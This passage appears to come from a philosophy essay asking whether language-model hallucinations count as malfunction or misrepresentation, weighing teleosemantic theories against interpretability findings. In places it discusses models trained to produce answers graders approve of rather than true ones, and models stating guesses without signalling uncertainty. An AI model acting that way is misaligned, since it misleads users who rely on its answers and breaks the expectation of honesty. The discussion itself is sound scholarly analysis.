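The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections in a simplified copy of the model, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself stop the model from answering the question about Michael Jordan. Many of the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

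### Correct answers that the model does not give

Sometimes a model's internal state contains evidence for the right answer while its output is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied this with *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input. They trained the probes to predict whether an answer was right, using four small models and ten sets of questions.

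The probes worked best at the words that stated the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe of Mistral-7b-instruct ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities and 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Suppose the right date of birth appears in 3 of the 30 answers and one wrong date in the other 27. Taking the most frequent answer gives the wrong date, but the probe might pick one of the three right answers. Using the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error, including cases where the model was mostly wrong. It helped very little where the model was already mostly right.

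A successful probe does not show that the model itself uses the information. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override others that favour true text, but they did not identify such mechanisms. Their probes, when trained on one kind of task, seldom outperformed the output probabilities on a different kind, so they probably had not found a general signal of truth. Even so, the results count against the view that nothing inside a model is sensitive to whether its answer is true. A defender of *Language Without Propositions* could reply that a sign of correctness does not amount to a representation of a proposition.

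Their probes could also predict quite well whether a model would give many different answers to a question, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions to which it would repeatedly give the same wrong answer, with scores between 0.59 and 0.67. Falsehoods in the training text may explain the difference. If many websites contain the same false date, the model's state when it outputs that date may be much like its state when it outputs a true one. The researchers did not trace the repeated errors to the training text, so this explanation is untested.

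### Documents that do not contain the answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from five families on three sets of questions, including some questions with no answer. In two of the sets, each question came with documents. A question could be unanswerable because a passage that looked relevant didn't contain the answer, or because the researchers who compiled the set had removed one of several documents the model needed.

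Nguyen and colleagues took each model's highest score for a first token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that would begin something like "I don't know". In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain. For one unanswerable question, the difference was 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one.

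On average, the difference ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 81 percent of the time. The models' internal states therefore contained information about which questions they could answer. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11 to 41 percent across models.

The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5 percent of the components they examined. Components in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers made it less likely to, though often not by enough to prevent an unsupported answer. Strengthening the later components a thousandfold hardly reduced the unsupported answers. But when a small classifier used the activity of all these components to choose between answering and abstaining, it was correct 12.2 percentage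 points more often than a choice based on the models' own scores.

This differs from what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where the tendency to decline was present by default and familiar names suppressed it. The two studies used different models, methods and questions, so both may be right. There is not yet good evidence that the same mechanism controls whether a model answers or declines in all language models.

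These tests mostly concern documents that lack an answer. For documents that contradict what a model has learned, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some attention heads supplied information from the prompt and others from training. The output would then depend on which contribution was larger. Suppose an obituary gives the month as June, but the training text gave it as March. If heads that copy from the obituary add 2 to the score of "June", heads that recall the training text add 3 to the score of "March", and the scores are otherwise equal, "March" would be about 2.7 times as probable.

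Search tools reduce hallucinations by putting relevant documents into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that these tools may not help with mistakes like miscounting the letters in a word. When a search for the botanist's birthday finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

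## Whether a hallucination is a failure of function

A language model that gives the wrong date of birth for the botanist may still have done what its training selected it to do. Pre-training rewarded it for predicting text, and fine-tuning rewarded answers that people or automatic checks approved. "14 March 1832" is a reasonable prediction of how the text might continue, and a person who could not check the date might approve of it, but it misinforms the user. Whether the hallucination is a failure of function therefore depends on whether the function in question is to predict text, to gain approval or to inform the user.

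### Success at predicting text

Suppose the model's only function is to predict text, and the training text contains no information about this birthday. Ignoring the year, the model does best by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If a text states the date, as such texts nearly always do, the loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If the model had given "unknown" a probability of 90 percent and divided the rest equally among the dates, the loss would have been about 8.2. The date the program picks will almost certainly be false, even though the model made the best possible prediction.

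*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. One speaker, Steve, considers a language model that outputs that the earth is flat. He argues that people can call this a hallucination only by comparing it with what they know, just as a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents the world only through its readers' interpretation. A theory that explains content without relying on interpreters needs a system that can be wrong "by its own lights". Steve thinks that, by this standard, the model is predicting tokens well and is not misrepresenting anything.

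He seems right about the false sentence, if predicting text is the model's only function. He also calls misrepresentation a kind of malfunction, which the optical illusion on the stairs rules out, but this argument doesn't need that claim. Such a model can still be wrong. A reader of the dialogue suggested that a "horse" state is mistaken about a cow at night if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. A language model can make the same kind of mistake. If a text begins "The plant closed in 1987, and the", a state for vegetation might become active and make "leaves" more probable than "workers", which would be a misreading by the model's own standard of predicting text.

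But such errors do not coincide with falsehoods. When a text repeats a popular myth, a state that helps the model predict the myth performs its function, and a state that makes the model predict the truth instead does not.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further than Steve and denies that these models represent anything. On this view, a high probability is not confidence and a gap in the training data is not ignorance, so the model has no belief that could be false, and hallucination is simply how the architecture behaves. The argument infers too quickly that a system without knowledge has no representations. A frog presumably has no knowledge in the demanding sense the argument requires, but on a teleosemantic theory its signal can still be false. On such a theory, whether a model represents the world depends on whether training gave any of its states a function that concerns the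 world.

### Functions directed at the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the states of a model that has learned only from text can be about things outside the text, independently of how people interpret them. Drawing on teleosemantic theories, they set two conditions for this. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

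Information about the world can reach a model indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, and the model learns from what they wrote. Most people have learned about enriched uranium in a similar way, through other people's words, and they can still think about it. The model differs in that all of its information about the world arrives this way.

The condition about history is harder to meet, because pre-training scores only the prediction of tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's *proximate function* and ask whether it also has *ultimate functions*, performed by predicting tokens. Their main candidate comes from fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, and have the model answer each several times. Workers rank the answers by norms such as truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings,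 and further training adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well. Inner states that carry correct information about the world help produce true answers, so this training tends to preserve them. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the model thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one.

On this account, a model can hallucinate often and still have content about the world. Prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than missing a real predator, but their alarm states are still about predators.

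Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes produce such functions. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. It was never given the rules or shown a board, but researchers found directions in its inner states that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training kept these states because they carried information about the board. If one of them marks an occupied square as empty, it is false, even if the network's predicted move is legal.

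Othello has strict rules that connect the moves with the board, but birthdays follow no such rules, so this argument gives little reason to think that pre-training alone made the model's state about the botanist a representation of her birthday. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues more generally that a match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of the world is not enough for content, although it remains a live possibility that models trained on text represent the world.

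In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) also finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content. GPT-3 was already impressive before any fine-tuning, and this sort of performance made people wonder whether such models use words meaningfully. He also imagines pre-training a model on an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model could presumably learn to predict that language very well.

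The example of the artificial language counts against deriving content from success at prediction alone. The objection that fine-tuning is marginal is weaker, because a short period of selection can give a trait a function if it explains why the trait is still there, and theories based on recent history give such periods particular importance. But fine-tuning must have affected the states in question. If it hardly changed the weights that produce answers about birthdays, those weights may have only the functions that pre-training gave them.

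In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do, and that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" because its training and its conditions of success differ so much from those of animals. This would complicate the verdict on the botanist, because the state behind "14 March 1832" would be true if it represented something like *a date that suits a person of this kind and period*.

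### Human beliefs in place of facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs.

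Suppose a worker judges 100 answers and approves only those that agree with her beliefs, which are right in 95 of the cases. She would approve 95 answers from a model that always matched the facts and all 100 from a model that always matched her beliefs. Fine-tuning on her approvals therefore favours answers that match her beliefs in the five cases where she is wrong.

If the states represent people's beliefs, a model that repeats a shared falsehood misrepresents nothing. Suppose most writers and most workers think people use only 10 percent of their brains. A model that outputs this claim has correctly represented their beliefs. If it output the truth instead, it would misrepresent those beliefs, so some of the answers users most need, such as corrections of popular myths, would count as errors under the theory.

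*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort the truths. It concludes that the models fit a philosophy in which truth is internal to the practice of using language, and regards factual hallucination as consistent with this.

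The conclusion about beliefs depends on where the explanation of the training stops, as with the workers who labelled wolves "dog". A developer who wants accurate answers may give the workers reference books, check their judgements against experts' and dismiss workers who make too many mistakes. The facts about brains then help to explain which judgements reached the model. One could say, on Neander's rule about causal chains, that training favoured agreeing with the workers as a means of agreeing with the facts. This description is much harder to defend if the developer never checks the workers.

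Automatic checks also weaken the case that a model's content is about human beliefs. When a program multiplies 17 by 23 and rewards the model for answering 391, nobody has to believe anything about the product, so the content would not be about anyone's beliefs. The reward still depends on the program and not directly on arithmetic, so a bug in the program would make it reward wrong answers.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model is connected to the world only through the people who judge its answers. A frog needs to catch the fly it represents, and it goes hungry if its signal misfires. A language model has no comparable need. A worker compares its answer with beliefs she has formed by living in the world, but training uses only a number that measures her approval. Cojocariu argues that the model therefore merely learns to satisfy the worker.

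A state can still be about the world, it seems, even if the reward that shaped it came from someone else. A dog learning to find explosives gets treats from a handler who knows where they are, and it gains nothing else from finding them. Its trained response can still be a false alarm about explosives. But the dog smells the explosives, while the model encounters only text about the things it describes. Cojocariu's objection is more persuasive when it rests on this lack of contact.

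To show why contact matters, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The word "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum to them, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own texts. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world and not the world itself. A teleosemanticist could reply that a frog in a pond full of pellets would also keep snapping at them, and that its signals would be false because their function comes from its ancestors' surroundings. The model's advice could be false on Mars for the same reason. So the example shows that the model does not update by itself, but not that its states lack content about the world.

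### Functions from public language and from use

An answer may be false without a false inner state behind it. Grindrod rejects fine-tuning as a source of content, then turns from theories of the mind to theories of language, including Millikan's. On Millikan's theory, people keep using a word or a grammatical form partly because it serves both speakers and hearers. She calls what it does for them its *stabilizing function*. Declarative sentences have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and they perform it when they correspond to the world in a certain way. A sentence has this function because of the history of its parts, regardless of what it does on a given occasion or what is going on in the speaker.

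"She was born on 14 March 1832" is therefore false if the botanist was born on another day, even if no state inside the model represents her. The hearer is the consumer of the sentence, and a false sentence can do hearers considerable harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented cases that they believed to be real.

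The route through language requires the model's words to belong to the same history as people's words. If an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace a sentence, it has not said anything, because the shapes have nothing to do with what those words are for. Grindrod argues that a language model is different because pre-training makes it sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word in one place and not in another. Those factors include the word's function, so the function helps explain why the model produces the word. He thinks a very simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one would not qualify. He grants that the explanation differs from the one for a human speaker and needs further investigation.

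He also adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. In a naming practice, *producers* deal directly with the person or thing named and add to what others know about it. *Consumers* pick up the name and the information that goes with it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Language models are only ever consumers. When a model attaches a false date to the botanist's name, it still makes a false claim about her, just as a historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle is still talking about Aristotle.

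This explains how the output can be false, but it does not show whether the network has failed at anything. A network whose only function was to predict text could perform that function perfectly when it produced a false sentence, even though the sentence did not perform its own function.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases the function of the whole system on people's intentions. A chatbot has the *deployment function* of answering factual questions if people design, deploy or use it for that, whatever its training rewarded. A part of the network has a function if it contributes to the function of the whole, even if the engineers know nothing about that part. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater. They did not know that minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist cracking, but on this account forming the plates was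 still the minerals' function.

The wrong birthday is then a failure of the chatbot's deployment function. This matches what users care about and what engineers usually want to explain when they look inside a model. But *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* also holds that a part misrepresents whenever it fails to carry the information it should. A part can fail by carrying no information at all, and it then seems to represent nothing rather than to misrepresent. The account also relies on intentions, so it cannot explain how content arises in the first place.

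### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is trying to report something it has misperceived. They prefer "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, Frankfurt's bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and what he states may be true. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models cannot care about truth and that their designers built them to produce text that merely looks like the work of someone who does. They use "bullshit" mainly in a weaker sense that requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead.

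Like Steve in the dialogue, they hold that a model produces falsehoods by the same process, working as usual, that produces its true statements. So they would presumably deny that the wrong birthday is a malfunction, and the evidence on missing facts supports them.

One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that a language model is not one. Teleosemantics raises a different problem, since a frog's signals can have the function of matching the world even though the frog doesn't care about truth. Similarly, fine-tuning could have preserved some of a language model's states because they led to true answers, even if the model is indifferent to truth.

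Whether fine-tuning does this depends on what it rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much more indifferent to truth a model's output becomes after fine-tuning on human preferences, using versions of two of Meta's smaller models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. It reports that this indifference arises systematically when training fits a model closely to the preferences people express. This is evidence against assuming that approval always selects for truth, but not against fine-tuning with reliable checks of accuracy.

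### Verdicts on the four causes

Ferrando and colleagues produced a clear case of malfunction in a language model when they altered a Gemma model's weights so that it could no longer signal that a name was unknown. Part of the network had lost an ability that training gave it, like the frog's damaged thalamus. A faulty copy of the weights file could have similar effects. Ordinary hallucinations, however, occur in networks whose weights are unchanged since training.

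The table treats answers as statements in a public language about the subject of the question.

| Cause of the answer | Malfunction | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact and guesses | No | Yes, if the guess is wrong |
| The training text repeats a falsehood | No | Yes, but not if the content is only about what people believe |
| The model has the information but does not use it | Only if a part has lost an ability it once had | Yes, in the answer, though an inner state may be true |
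| The answer conflicts with a document in the prompt | Usually not | Yes, if the question is about the document; otherwise it depends on the facts |

### The rewarded guess

Guessing at a missing fact, such as a person's birthday, is the clearest example of how a selected behaviour can succeed while the statement it produces is false. Developers' tests often reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues showed that under right-or-wrong grading, even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Fine-tuning on such grades would therefore favour guessing at birthdays, though only weakly.

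In this simple case, only true guesses earn reward, so the 364 in 365 that were wrong did not help to preserve the habit of guessing. On Millikan's approach, the explanation of how guessing succeeded therefore has to mention true answers, even though they were rare. The habit resembles the male hoverfly's readiness to chase anything of roughly the right size. The model that answers "14 March 1832" has behaved as training favoured, and nothing in it is broken, but its answer has not done what earned guesses their reward, which was to state the truth.

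So a false guess is still a failure, even though training rewards guessing and does not penalize the model for guessing wrongly. Training selected the guessing without selecting the falsehoods, which were by-products, like the hoverfly's pursuit of pebbles.

The verdict changes if those who grade the answers cannot tell true from false. Suppose a guess is right with probability c, and they accept a plausible wrong answer with probability q. The expected reward for a guess is then

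c + (1 − c) · q.

If c is 1/365 and q is 0.2, the expected reward is about 0.2, and only about 1.4 percent of it comes from true answers. The guesses succeeded because they sounded right, whether or not they were. Training would then have favoured plausible dates, and "14 March 1832" would perform the function of being plausible well. If a guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, true answers supply 83 percent of the reward, and there is a better case that the function is to produce true answers.

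Kalai and colleagues note that many tests use language models to grade answers, and that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. To find out which function a model's guesses have, researchers would need to know how often training rewarded false answers of the same kind. Developers could estimate this by checking a sample of rewarded answers against reliable records.

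It is also unclear whether any inner state is false when the model guesses. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365 and has an active state that marks the botanist's name as unfamiliar. These states may be accurate. Nothing specifies 14 March until the program picks that date at random. The resulting sentence is false, but the network may never have represented the botanist as born on that day. A confident wrong answer is different, because the network itself gives one date a higher probability than the others.

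The model's answer can misinform the user even if it is only a guess, because she does not know the right answer and the wording gives her no sign that the model is guessing. A student who guesses a date in an examination does not mislead the examiner, who knows the right answer and expects some guessing. Guessing without saying so suited the tests that rewarded it, but it fails in a service that people use as a reference book. If the model had answered "perhaps 14 March, but this is a guess", it would still have guessed, but it would not have misrepresented how much evidence it had.

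### Falsehoods that people share

If the training text repeats a wrong date or a popular myth, the model may reproduce the error without any fault, because its pre-training function is to predict what people write. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the answer is still false if fine-tuning rewarded accuracy in that area. The model then has two conflicting functions, and when it repeats the error it performs the one from pre-training but not the one from fine-tuning.

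*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* implies that there is neither malfunction nor misrepresentation if the model's states represent what people believe and people do believe the myth. That may be right about the inner states of a model whose judges also believed the myth, but it can't be right about the sentence "People use 10 percent of their brains." The words in that sentence get their functions from their use in countless other sentences, so repeating it often does not make it true. The sentence is about brains rather than people's opinions, and a reader who relies on it will have a false belief about brains.

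### Information that does not reach the answer

Probes by Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model can contain evidence for the right answer and still output a wrong one. The inner state may then be true while the answer is false, so any fault would lie in how the network uses the state. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. If so, the same inner state could lead to a right answer before post-training and a wrong one after it.

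This is the most likely of the four causes to involve malfunction, but unused information does not prove malfunction. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found components that make a model less likely to answer. Tripling the strength of these components reduced unsupported answers in all ten models. In Qwen 4B, a small model from Alibaba, the rate fell from 38 to 15 percent.

The abstaining components were working, but other parts of the network outweighed them. That is more like a healthy heart that cannot cope with extreme pressure than like a diseased one. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, and training may never have made the components stronger. A different case is a model that used to decline such questions but began to invent answers after developers trained it further on computer code. If its abstaining components had weakened only as a side effect, they would have lost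 the ability to do what they were for, and the false answers would involve both malfunction and misrepresentation. If the later training had also rewarded guessing, the change would be more like the emu's loss of flight, since an emu's wing is no longer for flying.

### Answers that conflict with a document

Suppose a user pastes in an obituary that gives the botanist's date of birth as 2 June 1832 and asks, "What date of birth does the obituary give?" The model answers "14 March 1832". This answer is false even if the obituary is wrong and she was born on 14 March, because the question was about the date in the obituary. If she was born on 14 March and the user had asked only when she was born, the same answer would have been true.

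Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. A model can pick up a task and its standard of success from several examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Instructions to answer from a document might work the same way, and an answer that ignores the document would then fail by a standard set in the prompt. This is a generous extension of teleosemantics, since a few lines of text do not select anything in the way that thousands of training steps do. Ordinary fine-tuning on documents and questions would be a safer basis for saying that a model has the function of reporting what a document contains.

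*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) proposes an explanation for why a model may depart from its prompt. As the network processes a text, its inner state can drift towards concepts that often occurred together in training, even when they do not fit the present context. If many texts connected the botanist with March, her name might pull the state towards March and away from the obituary. Such associations usually helped the model during training, so the drift is no more a malfunction than a healthy eye's response to an optical illusion. But if the state's function is to register what the obituary contains, then the state is false as well as the answer.

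The obituary may also contain no date of birth. If the model answers "14 March 1832" as though it had found the date there, it misrepresents the obituary. But if the user asked only when the botanist was born, and she happened to be born on that day, the answer is true and no part of the network need have malfunctioned. Engineers would still call it a hallucination, because neither the obituary nor anything the model had learned supports it.

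## Whether training history settles what a network gets wrong

On a teleosemantic theory, the answers "goose" and "14 March 1832" are errors partly because of events that happened before anyone asked for an answer. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), such theories are controversial because they make the content of present states depend on the past. Some critics object that this leaves no room for a state that has always been wrong. Others object that content about the world explains nothing, and still others that exact duplicates should not differ in their mistakes.

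### A state that has always been wrong

Haugeland's birds were wrong about striped butterflies for generations, but the same inner state was right about poisonous yellow ones. Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) considers states that are never right. If nothing is coloured, as some philosophers believe, ripe tomatoes still cause experiences of red every day, and all those experiences are false. Mendelovici compares such states to a test that gives consistent scores but does not measure what it is meant to measure.

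A state like this can be useful. Someone who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park whether or not it is red. If sugary things taste sweet and many poisons taste bitter, people will tend to eat the right things even if sweetness and bitterness do not exist.

This usefulness is a problem for teleosemantics. Nothing has the redness that people experience, so the experience of red helped their ancestors by occurring with the way of reflecting light that triggers it. A theory that bases content on what helped therefore implies that the experience represents that way of reflecting light, and so is true.

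The theory does allow R to be wrong every time if P was present during selection and has since disappeared. Mendelovici argues that this would not last, because responding to Q would now be what helps, and R would come to represent Q in later generations. She calls a case of constant error *clean* if the state is also useful, stable over generations and dependably caused, so that its only fault is being false. In her view, teleosemantics rules out clean cases because it ties truth to another sort of success, so a state can be false only if something else has also gone wrong.

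Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that the theory allows a great deal of regular error. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that respond to fast-moving air and make them run. Selection favoured this response because a predator was sometimes there, so the cockroach's internal state represents a predator, even though most of the alarms are probably false. A visual illusion can make people misjudge a circle's size in the same way every time, as a by-product of a system that usually gets sizes right. A toad raised in a laboratory, where every small moving thing is a nutritious pellet, can be wrong about its food all its life.

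Artiga agrees that, under the theory, R cannot represent P if Q explains why selection favoured the mechanism behind R. But he thinks pointing this out is "just a different way of stating the theory".

In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) tightens her definition to require that every application of the state be false, which excludes the cockroach. She answers that a consequence of a theory can be unacceptable no matter how directly it follows. Her example is the sense of heaviness, which helps people recognise objects but also leads them to expect that something hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. That expectation would make sense if the experience represented heaviness as a property of the object alone, even though a relation between the object and other things triggers it. Teleosemantics would rule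 out that explanation in advance for any stable case.

She also objects that the theory makes it too easy to prove that colours exist, since a person could infer it from having useful experiences of red. Artiga accepts the inference but denies that it is easy, because he thinks only science can establish what experiences of red represent. He adds that if these experiences have never tracked anything, they represent nothing and are not false either.

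### Wolves with the wrong label

Suppose workers label every wolf in a training set "husky", and the set contains no huskies. The classifier will learn to label wolves "husky" and will keep doing so after release. To a user, this looks like a clear case of misrepresentation, in which a properly functioning network makes the same mistake every time.

Wolves, but no huskies, help explain why the weights have their values. So the state behind the answer might represent wolves, wolf-like patterns, or pictures that these workers would call "husky", and on each reading it is true of a new wolf. The word on the screen is false, because its meaning comes from how people use it. An engineer could correct the mistake without changing the weights, by changing the text attached to that output from "husky" to "wolf". It is hard to see what inner error would remain, so Artiga's answer seems right in this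 case.

Renaming does not help if the labels mix two kinds of animal. Suppose the workers label every dog "dog", but also give that label to a randomly chosen share q of the wolves and label the rest "wolf". The classifier cannot distinguish the mislabeled wolves from the others, so it minimizes its average loss on wolves by giving "dog" a probability of q. If q is 0.3, "wolf" is still the more probable label for a wolf and the labeling errors do little harm, but if q is 0.6, the classifier answers "dog" for every wolf.

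In the second case, answering "dog" lowered the loss for both animals. A teleosemantic theory can count the answer as false of wolves only if the labels mattered during training because they indicated the animals. That condition becomes less plausible as q approaches 1, because fewer of the rewarded answers depended on distinguishing dogs from wolves. At q = 1, it is hard to deny that the answer has the content *dog or wolf*.

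Mendelovici's argument about later generations doesn't fully apply to networks, because engineers usually fix the weights at release. Suppose a classifier identifies a rare newt by its spots. The newt dies out, and only a common species with the same spots remains. Every later identification of the rare newt is false, and no further selection changes the classifier's content to match what now triggers it, so the error could last as long as anyone runs the program. The error still depends on a change in the surroundings, so Mendelovici would presumably not call it clean. If people kept the classifier because it was good at finding the common newt, its content might begin to change.

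### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan doubts that content about the world helps explain anything. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* sets out her view before criticising it. Egan holds that cognitive scientists explain an ability by identifying a mathematical function that some part of the brain computes, then adding facts about the surroundings that show why computing it is useful. The retina, for example, smooths out the pattern of light falling on it. Neighbouring cells usually receive about the same amount of light, so the smoothing makes sharp changes stand out and helps the animal detect edges.

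In Egan's view, the retina's states represent only their *mathematical contents*, the inputs and outputs of the function the retina computes. Saying that the retina represents edges adds a "gloss", a convenient summary that scientists choose to suit their interests. If she is right, philosophers who argue about whether the classifier's "goose" state represents geese or a pattern in the image file are arguing about which summary is more convenient.

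Facchin thinks adversarial examples are a counterexample, because mathematical contents can explain failures only if the failures vary with them. For instance, if someone's hand overshoots a cup because her motor system calculated too large a movement, a larger miscalculation will produce a larger overshoot. But an altered picture often produces the same wrong answer in classifiers with different weights and numbers of layers, so the failure stays the same while the mathematical contents differ.

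He adds that adversarial examples surprised researchers even though they knew what function classifiers compute. He also argues that the explanations researchers have since proposed refer to the world. For example, the features Ilyas and colleagues describe are meant to capture noticeable properties of things, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks do not distinguish between looking like something and being that thing.

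The argument from different weights is too quick. Consider two tiny networks, each of which multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b:

score = b · a · x.

Suppose two networks each compute abx, one with a = 2 and b = 3, and the other with a = 1 and b = 6. They have no weight in common, but both compute 6x, so any change to x that fools one will fool the other. Large classifiers don't compute exactly the same function, but they may agree in the respects that matter to an attack. The transfer that Stevinson and colleagues produced in small networks depended on how freely the networks could arrange their features, and that arrangement is mathematical. Researchers' surprise at adversarial examples also proves little, since people can know a function without knowing all its consequences. Goodfellow and colleagues later calculated misleading patterns from the gradient without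 referring to what the pictures showed.

Egan could also appeal to facts about the network's surroundings. Facchin replies that a classifier's only contact with the world is its data, and that adversarial examples transfer even between networks with different training sets. But the experiment he cites, by Szegedy and colleagues, used separate halves of the same data, so both training sets came from the same surroundings. Ilyas and colleagues also made a classifier less vulnerable by changing only its training pictures. Egan can therefore explain at least some attacks by saying that the network computes a function that gives weight to a faint pattern, which cameras usually record when they photograph geese. This explanation mentions geese as part of the surroundings without making them the content of an inner state.

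Facchin's case is stronger on why the answer is a mistake at all. Egan explains failures as miscalculations, but the classifier that outputs "goose" has multiplied and added correctly at every step. Its answer is wrong only in relation to the dog, or to what someone wanted to know about the dog. Facchin argues similarly that miscalculating the square root of 75 doesn't explain why a person fails to grasp a cup, unless the number stands for something like the cup's distance. Egan can reply that "mistake" belongs to the gloss, because it reflects people's interests. A teleosemanticist will say that the term reflects what the training selected, whatever anyone's present interests are.

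Assigning mathematical contents to a network does not make its content determinate either. Facchin describes a device that uses two signals, @ and #, and outputs @ only if both of its inputs are @. The device computes "and" if @ means "true", but "or" if @ means "false". Building it into a larger machine does not help, since an interpreter can swap the two meanings throughout. A theorist who gives up the content *dog* because the training fits several descriptions will meet the same difficulty with numbers and truth values.

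### Two networks with the same weights

The network that tells dogs from cats by shape and texture has only two weights, a = 1 and b = 2. Suppose a program with no training data draws each weight at random from the 101 values from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. On average, it will draw this pair once in 10,201 attempts. The resulting network gives every picture the same answer as the trained one does, including "dog" for the cat whose fur someone has edited.

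If the trained network's state represents dogs, its answer is a mistake. On a theory that derives all content from history, the random network's state represents nothing, so its answer is neither correct nor mistaken.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) reports that Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander accept the corresponding result for Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person: it cannot misrepresent anything. Lalor illustrates their reason with a heart attack. If a clot blocks a man's artery, something is wrong with him. Suppose an exact duplicate of him, clot included, appears by chance at that moment. It clutches its chest too, but the lump of muscle inside isn't there because earlier hearts pumped blood, so it isn't supposed to do anything. These philosophers argue that without a standard for working properly, there is no standard for representing correctly.

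Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts. Millikan and Papineau answer that they are proposing an empirical theory of what content is, not analysing the everyday concept, so intuitions about imaginary creatures count for little.

Defenders of historical theories of content disagree about how a duplicate such as Swampman could acquire content. Millikan and Neander hold that he could not learn, since a creature without an evolutionary past could only go through something that resembles learning. Shea thinks feedback would be enough. Lalor thinks Swampman could acquire content in a moment. If a fly is buzzing around him and his eyes and hand follow it, his state is already about the fly. But if something moved him from planet to planet, each with its own fly-like insects, before he had finished looking at any of them, his states would be about none of them.

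The random network would probably soon acquire a history. Engineers who came across it would test it on labelled pictures and keep it rather than the thousands of useless random networks, which is already a form of selection on an account like Garson's. A copy of a trained network has a history too, because someone copied its weights from the original. So the odd verdict applies mainly to networks that nobody has yet tested or found a use for.

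Tying content to training history is still awkward for researchers who study networks from the inside. If a trained network and a randomly generated one are identical, no measurement of weights or activity could show which had made a mistake, and retraining both in exactly the same way would change them identically. Whether a banknote is genuine also depends on its history, and no examination will distinguish a perfect forgery from a real note. But nobody explains why a vending machine accepts a banknote by saying that it is genuine, whereas representations are supposed to help explain what a network does. A teleosemanticist can answer that content explains why the trained network is good at its task, and that the random one is good at it by luck.

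### Errors as bad predictions

The reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* who discussed the cow at night proposed a standard that does not refer to history. Under it, we can tell what a "horse" state means, and whether it is mistaken, from the predictions it leads to. Suppose a flashlight would reveal brown fur on a horse and black and white patches on a cow. If the state leads the observer to assign 50 percent to each, it means *horse or cow at night* and is not mistaken. If it leads the observer to assign 95 percent to brown fur, it is mistaken when the animal is a cow.

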